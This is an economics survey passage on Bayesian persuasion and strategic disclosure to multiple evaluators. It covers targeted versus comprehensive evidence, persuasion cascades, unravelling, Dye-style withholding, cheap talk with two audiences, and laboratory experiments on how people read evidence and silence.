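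Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that private persuasion is never better for the sender than public persuasion and may be worse. This seems to contradict the results above, but Wang reaches it because the model allows only one kind of private evidence. The sender designs a single test, and each voter sees the result of her own independent run of it, as if a drug company ran a separate trial for each group of scientists at the regulator. The sender cannot coordinate the results or give different voters different tests, so he cannot use the scheme with rare exceptions.

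A majority is harder to win when the sender runs the test independently for each member. Suppose three members decide by majority on a product with a prior of 0.3, and each has a threshold of 0.5. With one public result, the sender can use the prosecutor's test and win approval 60 per cent of the time. If he runs that test separately for each member, a member who sees a pass is pivotal only if exactly one of the other two has seen a pass. The remaining member must then have seen a fail. Only bad products fail this test, so the member who saw the pass infers that the product is bad whenever her vote matters, and she refuses.

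If all the members follow their own results, the sender can win their votes only with a test that sometimes fails good products. His best approval rate in this example is then about 40 per cent, by calculation. He can reach 60 per cent if one member always refuses and the other two follow their results, because approval then requires unanimity between those two. The outcome therefore depends on which equilibrium the members play, and no equilibrium gives him a higher approval rate than the public test would.

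*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) lets the sender correlate the private signals and treat voters differently, so he can again create several winning coalitions. A voter belongs to more than one of them and cannot tell from her own signal which one she is in. In a later model by Wang and co-authors, a voter loses something personally by voting for the proposal, and the sender does better with private communication than without it.

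### How much each evaluator learns

Under unanimity the sender cannot use these schemes, but he may still be able to decide how much each evaluator learns. Bardhi and Guo compare two kinds of evidence for regulators who each care about a different aspect of a project. Comprehensive evidence can depend on every aspect, while targeted evidence depends only on the aspect that the regulator receiving it cares about.

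If the sender uses comprehensive evidence, he leaves one or more of the strictest regulators exactly at their thresholds, so they gain nothing. More lenient regulators may benefit, as the lenient medicine agency did from a joint report written for the strict one.

Targeted evidence can divide the regulators into up to three groups. The strictest learn the full truth about their own aspects. The middle group gets blurred evidence. The most lenient learn nothing from the sender and rubber-stamp the project, because they can rely on the stricter regulators to stop most bad projects.

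Two of Bardhi and Guo's examples illustrate the groups. In both, each of three aspects has about a 26 per cent chance of being good, and all three are good or all three bad 96 per cent of the time. A regulator's standard is the number of good approvals she needs to make up for one bad one.

| | Strictest | Middle | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards in the first example | 41 | 40 | 39 |
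| Chance that a bad aspect passes | 0 | 61% | 64% |
| Standards in the second example | 31 | 30 | 24 |
| Chance that a bad aspect passes | 0.3% | 52% | 100% |

The strictest regulator in the first example would approve on weaker evidence, and if she were the only evaluator, the sender would give her no more than she needed. Here he gives her the full truth because it makes her approval more convincing to the other two, who will then approve more often when their own aspects are bad. Bardhi and Guo call such a regulator an "information guard". In the second example, the most lenient regulator approves automatically.

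Full disclosure helps only when there are at least three regulators and the aspects are moderately correlated. With two regulators, the improved effect on the other one is too small to make up for the lost approvals. If the aspects are nearly independent, one regulator's approval is weak evidence about another's aspect. If the correlation is very high, the strictest regulator's approval is enough to convince the others even without full disclosure.

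In the first example, the sender loses very little by using targeted evidence. Bardhi and Guo's figures imply that the project passes about 24.9 per cent of the time with targeted evidence and could pass about 25.5 per cent with comprehensive evidence. The difference is larger for the strictest regulator, who never approves a project that is bad for her when the evidence is targeted. With comprehensive evidence, her losses from bad approvals cancel out all her gains from good ones.

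When less than unanimity is enough, all the regulators prefer targeted evidence because it prevents the sender from guaranteeing approval. To guarantee it, he would need enough regulators to approve whatever their own aspects were like. Their approvals would then convey no information, and by assumption none of them would approve on the prior alone.

### Choosing who examines the evidence

Examining evidence also takes time and effort, and an evaluator may decide not to do it. Caillaud and Tirole build their model around this effort. A committee member gains G if a project suits her and loses L if it does not. The sender decides who receives a detailed report but cannot make the report less precise. A member who receives it can spend effort c to study it and learn for certain whether she would benefit.

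For a member deciding alone, with probability p that she benefits, studying the report is worth pG − c because she approves only if the project suits her. Approving without looking is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and refusing is worth nothing. Comparing these values gives three thresholds:

- Studying the report is better than refusing if p is at least c/G.
- Approving without looking is better than refusing if p is at least L/(G + L).
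- Approving without looking is better than studying the report if p is at least 1 − c/L.

With a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Member's prior | Caillaud and Tirole's term | Without a report | With a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Hard-core opponent | Refuses | Refuses without reading it |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Mellow opponent | Refuses | Studies it |
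| 0.5 to 0.9 | Moderate ally | Approves | Studies it |
| Above 0.9 | Champion | Approves | Approves without reading it |

A sender who faces one moderate ally should withhold the report, since the ally will approve without it. If he faces a mellow opponent, he has to provide the report, and he wins her approval with probability p.

Now suppose two members must both approve, with priors of 0.45 and 0.30, and their benefits are nested, so any project that suits the second member also suits the first. Out of 100 projects, 30 suit both, 15 only the first and 55 neither. Both members would refuse without evidence.

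The sender gives the report only to the first member, who studies it and approves 45 projects. The second member knows that 30 of these 45 suit her too. That share, two thirds, is above her threshold of 0.5, so she rubber-stamps all 45. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The sender wins with probability 0.45, although the second member would have approved only 30 projects if she had studied the report herself.

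A friendlier first member can lower the sender's chance of approval. If her prior rises to 0.65 and the second member's stays at 0.30, then of 100 projects, 30 suit both members, 35 suit only the first and 35 suit neither. The first member would approve 65 projects after studying the report, but only 30 of them, or 46 per cent, suit the second member. That is below 50 per cent, so the second member no longer accepts the first's endorsement. The sender has to give the report to the second member and let the first rubber-stamp her choice, and his chance of approval falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

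The switch comes when the first member's prior is 0.60. As her prior rises to that point, the sender's chance of approval rises to 0.60, but just beyond it the chance drops to 0.30. A first member with a prior above 0.9 would be no use as an examiner for a second reason, since she would approve without reading anything.

The change also affects the members' payoffs. With the lower prior, the first member's average payoff per project is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and the second's is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. With the higher prior, the first member gets 0.30 and the second gets 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The first member does worse even though more of the projects suit her, because the second now rejects those that suit only the first.

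A cascade works only if the members' interests overlap. If the original priors of 0.45 and 0.30 were independent, neither member would learn anything from the other's endorsement. Both would have to study the report, and the sender would win with probability 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. If their interests conflicted, the first member's approval would be bad news for the second, who would have to examine the project herself.

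An endorsement can even win over a hard-core opponent. Suppose the second member's prior is only 0.08. Alone, she would refuse without opening the report. But if the first member has a prior of 0.15 and approves after studying it, the second can be 53 per cent sure that the project suits her, and she approves. Adding a member with a veto can therefore help the sender. If each member is equally likely to have a prior of 0.15 or 0.08, a single member approves 7.5 per cent of projects on average. Two members approve 11.25 per cent if their benefits are nested, because only one of them needs to be willing to study the report. In Bardhi and Guo's model, where examining evidence takes no effort, an extra member never helps the sender.

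In Caillaud and Tirole's cascade, the members vote at the same time. The second member's vote matters only if the first has studied the report and approves, so she can assume this has happened without seeing the first member's vote. Cascades are therefore consistent with the finding that staging gains nothing under unanimity. The sender benefits from choosing who examines the evidence, and this benefit doesn't require the members to vote in sequence.

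Timing adds little even when both members must study the report. The first member will study it only if the chance that the project suits both of them is at least c/G, and each would apply the same test if they studied it simultaneously. The only benefit of going in sequence is that the second member doesn't have to study the report if the first has already rejected the project.

The sender can gain more by hiding which members have studied the report. Suppose two members each have a prior of 0.4 that a project suits them, and every project suits both or neither. If one member openly studies the report, the sender wins approval 40 per cent of the time, and the other member is more certain than she needs to be to approve. The sender can instead commit to a secret lottery. He asks only the first member to study the report a quarter of the time, only the second a quarter of the time, and neither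 half the time. He asks anyone not chosen to approve without studying it.

Out of 100 projects, a member is asked to approve 75 without looking at them herself. Nobody has looked at 50 of these, of which 20 are good. Her colleague has looked at the other 25 and approves the 10 good ones. Her vote therefore matters for 60 projects, exactly half of which are good, so she is just willing to approve. The sender wins approval 70 per cent of the time.

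The ordinary cascade can still work if the members talk to each other. A member who has studied the report and likes the project wants it to pass as much as the sender does, so she has no reason to hand the report to her colleague. The lottery cannot work if the two members compare instructions before voting, because they will sometimes discover that neither has studied the report.

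## What if the sender can withhold bad results?

Khantadze and colleagues prove their results for a sender who has to report every test result. Many companies have no such duty. A drug maker awaiting approval, for example, may be free to tell investors about a trial result late or not at all. If the sender can withhold results, evaluators have to decide what his silence means, and staged disclosure may no longer help him.

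### Silence as bad news

Suppose a sender holds a test score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. He can withhold the score but not forge it, and he wants evaluators to think as well of his product as possible. If every sender kept quiet, an evaluator would expect a score of 5.5, so a sender with a 6 or higher would do better to publish. Once those senders publish, silence means a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 publish too. The average then falls to 2, so senders with a 3 publish, and then to 1.5, so senders with a 2 publish. Only a sender with a score of 1 has no reason to publish.

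Economists call this unravelling, and it is central to Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 work on voluntary disclosure. The argument requires that everyone knows the sender has the evidence, that publishing it costs him nothing, and that evaluators can verify what he publishes. Evaluators must also draw the right conclusion from silence, which real people may not do.

Unravelling can eliminate the gain from staging. Suppose the sender knows which of the 240 medicines are good and can prove it. Each agency approves the 120 that he proves to be good and refuses the rest, so he wins 240 approvals whether the agencies decide together or in turn. Under commitment, he wins 300 if they decide together and 350 if they decide in turn. There are also 160 pesticides. If a pesticide breaks down, he would like to withhold this until the farm agency has approved it, and then prove it to the water agency. But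 the farm agency knows that he would prove a pesticide lasts if he could, so it refuses any pesticide without that proof. He wins 160 approvals under either procedure.

However, unravelling reveals only what the sender already knows. Suppose he has run only the coarse test on the medicines, and both agencies know this. He publishes the 200 passes, and the lenient agency treats a missing result as a fail. After it has decided, he runs the finer test, and the strict agency approves the 150 medicines that pass. He wins all 350 approvals without any duty to report failures. The result in the pesticide example also holds without such a duty. A pesticide that passes the first test is worth 1.25 approvals to the sender on average, and one that fails is worth 1, so he publishes every pass and the farm agency again treats a missing result as a fail.

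So the sender doesn't need commitment in these examples, but he must not learn the finer result before the lenient agency decides, and the agencies must know that he hasn't learned it.

### A sender who may have nothing to report

Evaluators often can't tell whether a silent sender is hiding a result or doesn't have one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. In the paper's model, a manager may not have the information and can't prove that he lacks it. Silence is then only moderately bad news, because investors can't tell managers who are withholding poor results from those who have none.

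To see how much they hide, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender has a probability of one half of holding evidence that reveals it. He withholds results below some cut-off t. A silent sender either has no evidence, in which case the expected quality is 1/2, or has a result below t, in which case it is t/2. The evaluator's estimate after silence is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

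(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2)

A sender whose result is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so this estimate must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The sender therefore withholds about 41 per cent of the results he gets. He is silent about 71 per cent of the time, and in roughly three of every ten of those cases he has a result and is withholding it.

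The cut-off falls as evaluators become surer that he has evidence. If the probability is q, the same calculation gives t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)):

| Probability that the sender holds evidence | Results he withholds |
|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.487 |
| 50% | Below 0.414 |
| 90% | Below 0.240 |
| 99% | Below 0.091 |
| 100% | None |

Even when evaluators are 90 per cent sure that the sender has run the test, he can hide nearly a quarter of his results. Evaluators can reduce this withholding by finding out whether he has run it. In Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, each investor learns with some probability whether the firm has received information, and the firm withholds less as that probability rises. A legal duty to disclose may not be enough to prevent withholding. In Dye (2013), firms with this duty still weigh the cost of complying against the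 penalty and the chance of getting caught.

This uncertainty can make staging backfire. Under commitment, an agency with a threshold of 0.4 approves all 240 medicines if it decides before the sender publishes anything. Now suppose the sender already has the finer result for half of them, chosen at random, and the agency doesn't know which half. If he publishes the 75 passes he has, 165 medicines remain, of which 60 are good. The agency gives each of these a 0.36 probability of being good, which is below its threshold, so it refuses them all. The sender gets 75 approvals from this agency, but he could have had 150 if he had waited until everyone knew he had all the results.

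In another equilibrium, he publishes none of the results, good or bad. Silence then carries no information, and the agency approves all 240 medicines. Which equilibrium he gets depends on how the agency interprets his silence, and without commitment he can't control that interpretation by promising to report everything.

### Why later disclosures look better

*Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) extends Dye's model to two dates and two pieces of evidence. A manager may learn two facts about his company, such as its revenues and its costs. On each date, he has a fixed chance of learning each fact he doesn't yet know, and he can publish any facts he has. Investors cannot see when he learned them. They set the share price at the company's expected value, and he wants a high price on both dates.

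If the manager ends up publishing only one fact, the final price is at least as high when he publishes it on the second date as on the first. Investors therefore do not reward early publication as a sign of candour. The delay itself is not good news about the company, because when the manager learns a fact has nothing to do with its value.

The explanation lies in the unpublished fact, y, rather than the published one, x. If he published x on the first date and nothing since, he may be hiding any y that is too low to raise the price. If he published x only on the second date, he may have known y on the first date without knowing x. But he would then have published y if it had been above the cut-off for that date, so late publication rules out some values of y that he could otherwise be hiding. The ruled-out values are all below the investors' current estimate of y, since he would publish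 anything above it, so excluding them raises that estimate.

A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all managers know it by the second date. As before, investors put a hidden y at 0.414 on average. Now suppose that half of the managers who know y learned it on the first date and would have published it then if it was above 0.2. The estimate rises to about 0.423. (These numbers are invented and ignore any link between x and y.)

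Guttman and colleagues also show that the price drifts down if a manager publishes one fact and then adds nothing, because investors think it increasingly likely that he has learned the other fact and is hiding it. Managers publish sooner if they care more about the first price, for example because they are about to issue shares or expect a takeover bid.

If the model's result also applies to regulators, a sender who holds back a good result may make a later regulator less suspicious of what else he has. The effect depends on regulators not knowing when he got each result, so a dated test report would remove it. The model also has no approvals. Its investors revise the price on the second date, whereas the first agency's decision was final.

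### Claims that nobody can check

Cheap talk can't persuade a single evaluator when the sender wants approval regardless of the facts, but a second listener can change his incentives.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a sender who knows which of two states of the world is true. Each audience wants to take one action in the first state and another in the second. The sender gets zero from an audience whose action doesn't match the state, and a positive or negative amount from one whose action does. A negative amount means he would rather mislead that audience. His private claims to an audience are credible only if his payoff from a matching action isn't negative in either state. In public, he has to give both audiences the same message, so his claims are credible only if the sum of those payoffs across the two audiences isn't negative in either state.

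The table shows the five possible cases with invented payoffs. Each pair lists the sender's payoff from a correct action in the first state, then in the second.

| Case | First audience | Second audience | Sum | Where the truth is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | In private with either, and in public |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | In private with the first, and in public |
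| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | Only in private with the first |
| No communication | 1, −1 | −3, 1 | −2, 0 | Nowhere |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate one-sided discipline with a firm that talks to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its market. The firm can be honest with investors but would always tell the rival to stay out. If it cares more about the investors than about keeping the rival out, the rival can believe what it says in public. If keeping the rival out matters more, investors can't believe the firm's public statements either.

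Mutual discipline may arise when a firm faces a bond-rating agency and a trade union. The firm wants the agency to think profits are high and the union to think they are low, so neither would believe it in private. These opposite temptations are not enough to make it honest in public. In the table, the sender cares more about the first audience in the first state and more about the second audience in the second. If instead a good rating were always worth 3 to the firm and modest wage demands always worth 1, it would claim high profits whatever the truth, and nobody would believe it.

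With two states, a sender who can be honest with each audience in private can always be honest with both in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds that when the sender can be one of three types, he can sometimes communicate credibly in private but not in public.

Even when the truth would be credible, the sender may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay with the firm as long as she thinks she has a reasonable chance of getting it. If he tells them the truth, one will leave, so he says nothing.

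The pesticide example barely meets the condition for honesty in public. If a pesticide lasts, the sender gets the farm agency's approval by telling the truth but loses any chance of the water agency's. If it breaks down, the reverse is true. Both sums are zero, so he has no reason to lie in public, and the agencies can believe him. He gets one approval per pesticide without running a test, as many as he would get with the best joint report. But if the farm agency's approval were worth even slightly more to him than the water agency's, he would claim that every pesticide lasts, and neither agency would believe him.

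Staging adds nothing to such claims. After the farm agency has decided, the sender wants the water agency's approval whatever the truth is, so the water agency ignores anything new he says. With the medicines, both agencies want the same thing and he would call every medicine good, so they learn nothing from his claims under either procedure.

### Advisers who vote in the open

A second decision maker can also make a group of advisers more honest. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* describes two city managers who are each deciding whether to build a solar power plant. The cautious manager will build only if the plant is at least 75 per cent likely to be cost-effective, and the eager one will build at 25 per cent. A committee of experts, each with an independent opinion, advises them both. Unlike a company seeking approval, the experts want a plant only if the facts support it,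 but their threshold is 50 per cent, so they disagree with each manager about how strong the case has to be.

Suppose three experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, and the prior probability that the plant is cost-effective is 50 per cent. If all three are in favour, that probability rises to 77 per cent. If only two are, it rises to 60 per cent. The cautious manager will therefore build only if all three vote in favour.

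If she is the only manager, open voting fails. An expert with an unfavourable opinion knows that his vote matters only if the other two are in favour. In that case the plant is 60 per cent likely to be cost-effective even after taking his own opinion into account, so he wants it built and votes yes. The other experts reason the same way, so the manager learns nothing from their votes.

The eager manager changes this calculation. She will build unless all three experts vote against, so an expert's vote also matters if the other two are opposed. Out of 1,000 plants, the cases in which an expert has an unfavourable opinion and his vote matters are:

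| Opinions of the other two experts | Whose decision his vote changes | Plants | Cost-effective plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | Cautious manager | 120 | 72 |
| Both unfavourable | Eager manager | 140 | 32 |
| Total | | 260 | 104 |

Only 40 per cent of the 260 plants are cost-effective, so he votes no, in line with his opinion. By the same reasoning, an expert with a favourable opinion votes yes. Both managers then learn everything the experts know. This works only if the experts care enough about both decisions. In this example, they must give the cautious manager's decision between 24 and 76 per cent of the total weight.

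Open voting is essential. Suppose the experts instead vote in private and the chair passes on a recommendation. The chair would recommend building whenever a majority was in favour. With three experts, a majority in favour makes the plant only 65 per cent likely to be cost-effective, which doesn't persuade the cautious manager, and a majority against doesn't deter the eager one. With 11 experts, a majority in favour makes the plant just over 75 per cent likely to be cost-effective, and both managers would follow the recommendation. The experts on this larger committee would prefer to vote in private because they would get the decisions they want, but the managers would still learn more from an open vote. Feddersen and Gradwohl therefore see a case for requiring open votes when a committee is well informed.

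The result also depends on the experts voting at the same time. If they vote in turn, the last voters can see which manager is still persuadable. An expert who has seen more yes votes than no votes knows that only the cautious manager can still be persuaded, so he votes yes whatever he thinks. Earlier voters anticipate this, so no vote persuades anyone, and the managers lose the information that simultaneous votes would provide.

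Feddersen and Gradwohl show that a single adviser who knew all three opinions would be equally honest only in two cases. He would reveal everything if he shared each manager's standard, or if the two managers' standards were practically the same and matched his own overall standard.

### How far the staging results carry over

Even without a duty to report, staging still offers a gain and the sender should still approach the most lenient agency first, as long as the agencies ask the same question, know which tests he has run, and can verify the results he shows them. Because they ask the same question, a result that is bad for him with one agency is bad for him with all of them. He therefore has no reason to withhold a good result, and the agencies can safely treat silence as the worst possible result.

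This reasoning is weaker when evaluators want different answers. A result that leads one evaluator to reject may lead another to approve, so when the sender stays silent with one evaluator, assuming the worst may help him with the next. The pesticide example still holds, but that doesn't establish the general theorem, which Khantadze and colleagues prove only under commitment. The flexible procedure, in which the results determine who decides next, is even harder to justify because it may need many small tests, and a sender who could run extra ones in secret would show only those that suited him.

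None of these models of withheld evidence or unverifiable claims includes evaluators who have different standards and make final decisions one after another. So it is still an open question whether staging helps a sender when the evaluators can't tell how much he already knows.

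## Do people and regulators respond as the models assume?

The models assume that an evaluator approves as soon as her belief reaches her threshold, and that the sender recognizes that a deliberately imprecise test serves him better than either telling the truth or lying. They also assume that she treats his silence as bad news if he has no duty to report. Economists have tested each of these assumptions in the laboratory, but no published experiment appears to test the theorem itself by giving one set of evaluators staged reports and another set a joint report. The participants were students rather than regulators, so the results are better evidence about human reasoning in general than about agencies with expert staff.

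### The prosecutor's game with coloured balls

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) studies persuasion in the laboratory with a game much like the courtroom example. In the game's simplest form, described in an early version of the work (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), a computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The evaluator earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever she guesses red. Before the draw, the sender moves sliders to set how often a red ball will produce the message "red", and how often a blue ball will. The evaluator sees these settings and then the message. The sender can't change the settings after the draw, so he has full commitment.

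The prior probability of red is 1/3, and the evaluator's threshold for guessing red is 1/2. The sender does best by sending the signal "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which should lead the evaluator to guess red two times in three.

Seventy undergraduates at New York University each played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with a randomly chosen partner each round. In the last ten rounds, the evaluators responded to evidence, but much less sharply than the judge in the theory. They guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the correct posterior was above 1/2, and 11 per cent of the time when it was below. The wording of the message also swayed them, although only the posterior should matter. When the posterior was 1/2 or more, they guessed red 62 per cent of the time after a "red" message and 38 per cent after a "blue" one.

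Part of this blur comes from averaging over evaluators with different thresholds. Nearly nine in ten evaluators followed a personal threshold in more than 80 per cent of their guesses, but only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the correct one. Some needed far more evidence than they should have, and others far less.

In theory, the sender's best test leaves the evaluator right at her threshold, but real evaluators may not side with him there. Fréchette and colleagues report that in two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, evaluators at that threshold, a posterior of 1/2, sided with the sender only about half the time. The best plan in theory would then win a third of the guesses instead of two thirds. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that against the evaluators in their own experiment, the sender did best by hiding part of the truth, though slightly less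 than the theory predicts. Telling the whole truth earned him less, and revealing nothing earned him least.

The senders varied as much as the evaluators. In 35 per cent of plays they chose something close to the predicted plan, reporting about half of the blue balls as blue. In another 29 per cent they were nearly honest, and in 24 per cent they called almost every ball red. Most senders kept to one style from round to round.

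The sender still gains from staging when evaluators waver near their thresholds, but he gains less. Suppose two agencies review 2,520 medicines, half of them good, and their thresholds for approval are beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 that a medicine is good. If both agencies approve exactly at their thresholds, the sender wins 3,150 approvals with a joint report and 3,675 with staged ones. Suppose instead that the lenient agency's probability of approving rises steadily from zero at a belief of 0.5 to one at 0.7, and the strict agency's does the same between 0.7 and 0.9. To be sure of approval, the sender has to aim for beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9. He would then win 2,800 approvals with a joint report and 3,200 with staged ones, so his gain from staging would fall from 525 to 400.

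The lenient agency also does better when the sender can't predict its reaction, because he then has to give it stronger evidence than a sharp threshold would require. With sharp thresholds, staging leaves the agency with no surplus. Here it approves 1,800 medicines, believing each has a 0.7 chance of being good. Of these, 1,260 are good, and the agency's surplus averages about 0.07 per medicine.

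### A plan that binds only some of the time

The main experiment varied how firmly the plan bound the sender and whether he could lie. A later version of the study, which its publisher lists as Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), reports results for 384 students in six groups. The sender first chose a public plan. Unless the plan was fully binding, he then learned the ball's colour and could secretly change what he would say. The computer used the public plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the group, and both players knew this probability. In three groups the sender could say anything, while in the other three the computer blocked false messages but let him send a blank one.

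Suppose 10 of 30 balls are red and 20 are blue, and a sender calls every ball red whenever he is free to change the message. His plan must bind at least half the time to persuade anybody. If an honest plan binds exactly half the time, 10 blue balls are still called red, so the message "red" is right in 10 cases out of 20, which is just enough to persuade. If an honest plan binds 80 per cent of the time, only 4 blue balls are called red, so the sender can design the plan to call some blue balls red too. He should still make it more honest than he would if it always bound him, to allow for the lies he will tell when it doesn't.

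When senders cannot lie, commitment has the opposite effect. A sender without it shows every red ball, so a blank message can only mean blue. A sender with full commitment does better by hiding the good news, sending a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The blank is then as persuasive as "red" was in the other groups.

Lizzeri and colleagues measure how much information the senders gave as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a correct reasoner would make. This correlation is 1 for the plain truth, 0 for messages that reveal nothing useful, and 0.5 for the prosecutor's best test.

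| How often the plan binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False messages blocked, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| False messages blocked, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| False messages allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False messages allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Every change was in the predicted direction. Commitment made senders who could lie more informative and those who could not lie less informative. The same students also behaved differently before and after learning the colour. Among those who could lie and whose plans bound 80 per cent of the time, the measure of informativeness was 0.43 for the public plan and 0.02 for the secret revision. Among those who could not lie, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Evaluators seem to have expected this, since their guesses followed the public plan when it was fully binding but hardly depended on it when it bound only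 20 per cent of the time.

The sizes are further from the predictions, especially in the last column. With a fully binding plan, the sender's ability to lie should make no difference, because he can achieve the same result with blanks as with false alarms. But the students gave much more information when the computer blocked lies, 0.77 compared with 0.34.

Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders planned as though they could change the message later. A sender who plans this way shows every red ball if they can't lie, which reveals too much, and calls every ball red if they can, which persuades nobody. Aversion to lying would not explain both mistakes, because it should make senders who can lie more informative, and those senders were less informative than predicted.

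A rule against false statements therefore helps evaluators more than the theory implies, even when the sender has fixed his tests in advance. The finding also makes it less likely that companies instinctively stage their reports in the best way. The undergraduates had 25 rounds of practice at a game with one evaluator and two colours, and many still missed the advantage of a blurred test. A company has lawyers and more at stake, but it faces a harder problem and gets fewer attempts.

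### How people read silence

The argument that senders will disclose bad results voluntarily depends on evaluators assuming the worst when a sender says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between an evaluator and a sender with private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many evaluators were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. The experiment also asked both sides about their beliefs. Senders withheld more when they expected evaluators to be trusting. Their expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to evaluators' gullibility.

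Unravelling can stop early if some evaluators are gullible. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 10, only a sender with a score of 1 had nothing to gain by publishing. Suppose instead that half of the evaluators take silence at face value and assume an average score of 5.5, while the rest work out what it implies. A sender who wants the highest average estimate then stays silent if his score is 3 or lower. The careful evaluators estimate a silent sender's score at 2, which is right on average, so the average estimate across both groups is 3.75, and a sender with a score of 3 would lower it by publishing.

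Disclosure was fuller in the ball game, where senders who could not lie and were free to revise their plans revealed almost everything. But the students in that game saw the outcome of every round, and they needed only one step of reasoning to interpret a blank message, because a sender with a red ball had an obvious reason to show it. Regulators probably get worse feedback. An agency may wait years to find out what a silent applicant knew, and if it refused the application, it may never find out.

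In approvals, the harm from taking a sender's silence at face value depends on what the agency does when it hears nothing. Suppose half of 240 medicines are good, and the sender proves which ones are and stays silent about the rest. An agency that takes his silence at face value still believes each unproven medicine has a 0.5 probability of being good. With an approval threshold of 0.6, it refuses them, as a sceptical agency would, but with a threshold of 0.4 it approves all 120 bad medicines. Taking silence at face value therefore does little harm where the evaluator refuses by default. It is more dangerous for decisions such as recalls, where the product stays on the market unless somebody produces evidence against it.

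Shoppers are in a similar position when a food has no label. Fréchette and colleagues cite Mathios's 2000 study of salad dressings. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat dressings used them voluntarily, while a range of high-fat dressings had none. Under full unravelling, all but the fattiest dressings would have carried a label, or shoppers would have assumed that any dressing without one was among the fattiest. When labels became compulsory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell, which suggests that many shoppers had not made that assumption. Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that when restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their hygiene scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness.

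The experiments that come closest to a sender with several evaluators involve claims nobody can check. Battaglini and Makarov (2014), in *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, varied the number of audiences and how far the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. Senders passed on more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages, and adding an audience had a clear effect. This supports the idea that people take account of who else is listening. But test results can be checked, unlike the claims in these games, so the experiment gives little guidance on when a company should publish its evidence.

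### Evaluators who move only part of the way

Even an evaluator who reads every report may not change her mind enough. Experiments have repeatedly found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but stop short of the correct posterior. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* models this as a weighted average. If the evaluator's current belief is b and the correct posterior is m, her new belief is αb + (1 − α)m, where α is the weight she keeps on her current belief. She then starts from this new belief when she reads the next report.

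If α is one half, each report moves an agency's belief halfway from its prior to the correct posterior. In the example of 240 medicines with a prior of 0.5, one report can then raise that belief to 0.75 at most, even if it proves that a medicine is good. The strict agency needs 0.8, so it approves nothing, whereas an agency that reasoned correctly would have approved 150. The lenient agency needs 0.6, so the sender has to make the correct posterior 0.7, and he wins about 171 approvals instead of 200.

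A second report helps him with the strict agency alone. If he first reveals which medicines are good, the agency's belief in each of them rises to 0.75. When he publishes the same proof again, that belief moves halfway from 0.75 to 1, reaching 0.875, and the agency approves all 120. A correct reasoner would ignore the second report because it contains nothing new.

Repetition is useful to an honest sender too. If he and the evaluator want the same decisions, he may have to repeat the truth before she is confident enough to act on it, and both of them gain. A sender can also repeat himself selectively. Suppose a company wants investors to think as well of it as possible, and they initially put the probability that it is sound at 0.5. The company reveals the truth and, if the news is good, repeats it once. Investors end at 0.25 after bad news and 0.875 after good news. The two outcomes are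 equally likely, so the average is 0.5625. If investors updated correctly, the average would stay at 0.5.

The same bias lets a sender keep trying to persuade after a test result has gone against him. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* illustrates this using the prosecutor and the judge, with a prior of 0.25, a conviction threshold of 0.5 and α equal to one half. Out of 588 defendants, 147 are guilty. The prosecutor's best single test flags all 147 and 49 innocent defendants. The correct posterior for these 196 is 0.75, but the judge moves only halfway there from 0.25, which brings her to 0.5, just enough to convict. The test has proved the other 392 innocent, but she still puts the probability that each is guilty at 0.125.

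He can now run a second test on the 392. It would flag any guilty defendant, and it flags one innocent defendant in 49. It flags eight people. A judge who starts at a 0.125 probability of guilt should move to 0.875 after such a result. She moves only halfway, to 0.5, and convicts all eight, although the first test had already cleared them. By calculation, a long series of much weaker tests could lead her to convict about 28.

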